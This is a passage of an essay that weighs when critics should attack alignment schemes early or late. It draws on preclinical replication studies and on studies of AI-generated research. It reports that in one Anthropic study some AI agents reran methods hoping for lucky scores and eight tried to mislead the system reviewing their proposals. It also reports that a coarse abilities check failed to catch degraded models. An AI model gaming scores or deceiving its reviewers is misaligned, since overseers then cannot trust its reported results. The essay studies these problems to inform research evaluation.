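The formula also leaves out repair. Suppose the group agrees to spend an extra 1 on attempted repairs before it drops anything, and this reduces f from 0.5 to 0.1. If R is 10, the early attack goes from a loss of 1.95 to a gain of 1.05. The repairs are worthwhile because they make a very damaging mistake less likely.

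Another simplification makes early attacks look worse than they are. Critics who end half of all sound schemes with mistaken objections would presumably end some flawed ones that way too, but the formula omits this benefit. If mistaken objections were just as effective against flawed schemes, the early result would improve from −4.65 to about −3.1.

Surviving the later attack would also be some evidence that a scheme is sound, since about a third of the survivors would be sound, compared with a tenth of the schemes before the attack. But the hardest problem is that nobody knows the real value of f. To measure it, someone would have to keep working on schemes that other people had abandoned.

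### When to test a treatment strictly

Medical researchers make a similar decision when they choose which treatments to move from animal studies to patient trials. Testing too strictly early on could discard a useful drug, while testing too leniently before a trial could expose patients to a useless or toxic one.

*Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation* (Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl, 2014) recommends a different kind of study for each stage. Exploratory studies use small, flexible experiments to develop theories of a disease and find candidate treatments. In confirmatory studies, which resemble clinical trials, researchers fix the hypothesis and design in advance and use enough animals to limit the effect of chance. Exploration should be sensitive enough to keep every treatment that might work, and confirmation should be specific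 enough to exclude every treatment that won't. In the formula, f should be low at first, and d should be high before anyone commits to a trial.

An early test can't both keep the candidates that work and reject all the others, partly because so few work. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 drugs are effective, and an early test keeps 95% of these and rejects 95% of the others. About 59 drugs pass, but only 9 or 10 work. An independent second test of the same quality would leave about 11 or 12 drugs, of which 9 work. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* argues similarly that a few successful replications can greatly increase confidence in a published finding, though more are needed when very few of the tested hypotheses are true.

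Kimmelman and colleagues add that a failed early experiment may mean little, because researchers are often still developing their measuring techniques while they test the treatment. The outsiders at the chemical plant could have the same problem if their simulation produced pressure readings that no real plant would. The reporter might then miss a leak for reasons unrelated to honesty.

In *Improving preclinical studies through replications*, Drude, Martinez Gamboa and colleagues (2021) turn this advice into a series of decisions. They think the usual threshold for statistical significance may be too strict for early experiments, especially in fields where few hypotheses are true. Researchers should begin by estimating the range of effects a treatment might have, and apply stricter criteria in later replications. At each decision point they can stop or proceed to the next experiment, but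 they can also refine the current one, an option the formula leaves out.

Neither paper gives a number at which a treatment should move from lenient to strict testing, but *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* shows what a sensitive early test can achieve. It examined 152 comparisons between genetic types of mice, some of which had received a drug. Across three laboratories, 53 of the differences held up. The original single-laboratory studies had found 46 of these 53, but they had also reported 59 differences that did not hold up.

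The formula can be roughly applied to these results. The original studies missed 7 of the 53 replicable differences, so f is about 13%. They correctly reported no difference in 40 of the other 99 comparisons, so d is about 40%. With the other early numbers unchanged and no useful lesson, the gain is about −0.5, far better than −4.65. Mouse experiments don't measure how well people judge alignment schemes, and a difference that failed to hold up across three laboratories could still be real. Still, the calculation suggests that a group unsure whether to attack early could make its attack more lenient instead of postponing it.

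A lenient attack on an alignment scheme could use the rule from the first stage of a staged attack, under which the group abandons the scheme only if it has a specific flaw they can't repair.

Varying the tests may help more than repeating one. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, ran simulations based on 440 animal studies. When they spread an experiment across two to four laboratories without using more animals, its estimated range contained the true effect up to 42 percentage points more often. Using more animals in one laboratory made the estimates less accurate. Similarly, two outsiders with different training may find more flaws in the reporter than two who specialise in pressure sensors.

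Strict tests take too much time and work for a field to run them on every early idea. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 German projects that tried to confirm earlier findings, each in at least two laboratories. The first funding period lasted four years. Procedures that worked in one laboratory sometimes failed in another, and some projects waited a long time for permission to use animals. The paper also cites a review showing that studies across several laboratories often find smaller effects than single-laboratory studies, or none at all.

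### When AI systems write the schemes

In the example, W, the loss from losing a sound scheme, is 100 because few people could produce another. If an AI system can write a similar one in an afternoon, W might be closer to 10. The early attack then has a net loss of only 0.15, or a net gain of 0.35 if AI also halves the effort the attack takes. Groups should therefore be more willing to attack schemes they can easily replace.

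Some alignment research already works like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and sycophancy. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent read the literature, described a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on public benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read one another's results before proposing their next method.

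The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the check on general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

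Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. But giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that a lack of human ideas was not what limited them.

In this setting, there is little reason to protect a scheme. A test takes well under a day, a discarded method takes almost no effort to replace, and the agents can learn from each failure. They go from proposing to testing several times a day, much more often than Christiano does with pencil and paper.

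However, W is low only when there are real alternatives. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained a model on its own answers after selecting the ones that didn't flatter the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Dropping one such method loses little, because dozens of others resemble it. But an objection to their shared approach could rule out all of them at once, and the loss might then be close to 100 again.

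A test that takes little effort can also miss the same flaw every time. The check on general abilities was too coarse to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. For all ten behaviours, the best method made its model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every model passed the check.

AI authors also give critics a reason to be suspicious earlier. A colleague reading a half-finished human plan can usually assume its author wants it to work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had only rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating produced a method the study reported as a success. But the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might do better.

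### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

When a test takes months, a group has to decide which schemes to test. It can ask experts to read the proposals, but their early judgements can be poor.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models that experts had already rated. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

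| Average rating out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before the work | 5.38 | 4.60 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Effectiveness, before the work | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.13 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas lost 0.63. The AI ideas had clearly scored higher at first. They scored lower afterwards, but with so few projects the final difference could be due to chance. Early ratings were only weakly related to later ones. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed more exciting at first tended to seem less exciting later.

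The first reviewers often assumed that an idea would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI proposals had also promised studies that were too expensive to run, such as asking native speakers of many languages to rate a model's answers. Six ideas had a human evaluation dropped for this reason, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

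If alignment schemes are similar, a panel that rates them before anyone has tried them will have a high f and a low d. It will reject some good ideas because they sound dull and keep some bad ones because they sound exciting. The comparison is limited because the first reviewers were rating ideas, not trying to break them, and a critic who has to produce a specific counterexample can't rely on an impression. All the ideas also involved new ways of prompting a model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far weaker than the systems of late 2026. The gap between AI and human ideas may have closed since then, but better AI authors would not make human reviewers better at predicting results.

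AI reviewers don't yet solve the problem either. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports ratings by 6,749 scientists of AI-written ideas derived from their own papers. AI judges, including the best general models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the best general models and was about as consistent with the experts as human peer reviewers are. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings could learn this preference and reject the unusual schemes that a field most needs to keep. Evans also measured opinions rather than results, so agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge can identify ideas that work.

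### More schemes than critics

Scientists in other fields already report having more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time doing more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main obstacle had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

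In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a *Scientific American* article by Peter Hall, Codreanu says that 46% of the people who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not measured the quality of the untested hypotheses. Their quality affects whether the backlog calls for more people to test good ideas or a quick way to throw out bad ones.

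Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could safely hand over alignment research to AI systems, and worries that they may not be able to tell good work from bad. He examines why some ideas are much harder to validate than others, and distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it.

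| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | An example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | They run experiments, interpret the results and test new predictions | Studying how a deliberately misaligned model behaves |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Criticising a scheme for systems that nobody can build yet |

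Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements can last for generations. He counts the original proposals for debate and iterated amplification as conceptual. An AI system could write hundreds of such proposals, which would reduce W, but critics would still miss many flaws and raise many mistaken objections. The agents in Anthropic's study did so well partly because their work was normal science.

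Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He thinks AI systems could do a huge amount of experimental alignment research, including experiments on better ways of evaluating arguments. He also suspects that people can build AI researchers as good as the best human ones without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he recognises that experiments on evaluating arguments are hardest to run where they matter most. In philosophy, for example, there is seldom an agreed answer to check against, so it is hard to tell whether a new method has improved people's judgements.

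When critics are scarce, a positive gain isn't enough to justify an attack, because the same people could be attacking something else. If c measures their time, the useful way to compare attacks is by their benefit, before subtracting c, divided by c.

| Attack | Benefit | Time | Benefit per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, on one replaceable scheme | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Later, on a scheme that people are about to rely on | 6.2 | 3 | 2.07 |
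| Early, on a replaceable scheme whose flaw teaches a lesson worth 20 | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 |

With these numbers, critics should first look for flaws that many schemes share, then attack whichever scheme someone is about to adopt. They can leave most of the others alone. If an AI system wrote 200 designs for the reporter and 190 of them learned from inspectors' answers, the critics could attack one of the 190 and focus on the inspectors.

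The outsiders would have to draw their conclusions carefully. If a mistaken objection made the group drop all 190 designs, W would be 100 again, and the benefit would fall from 6.25 to 1.75, which is less than the benefit of the later attack for the same time. The group should try several repairs on the one design before applying the verdict to the rest.
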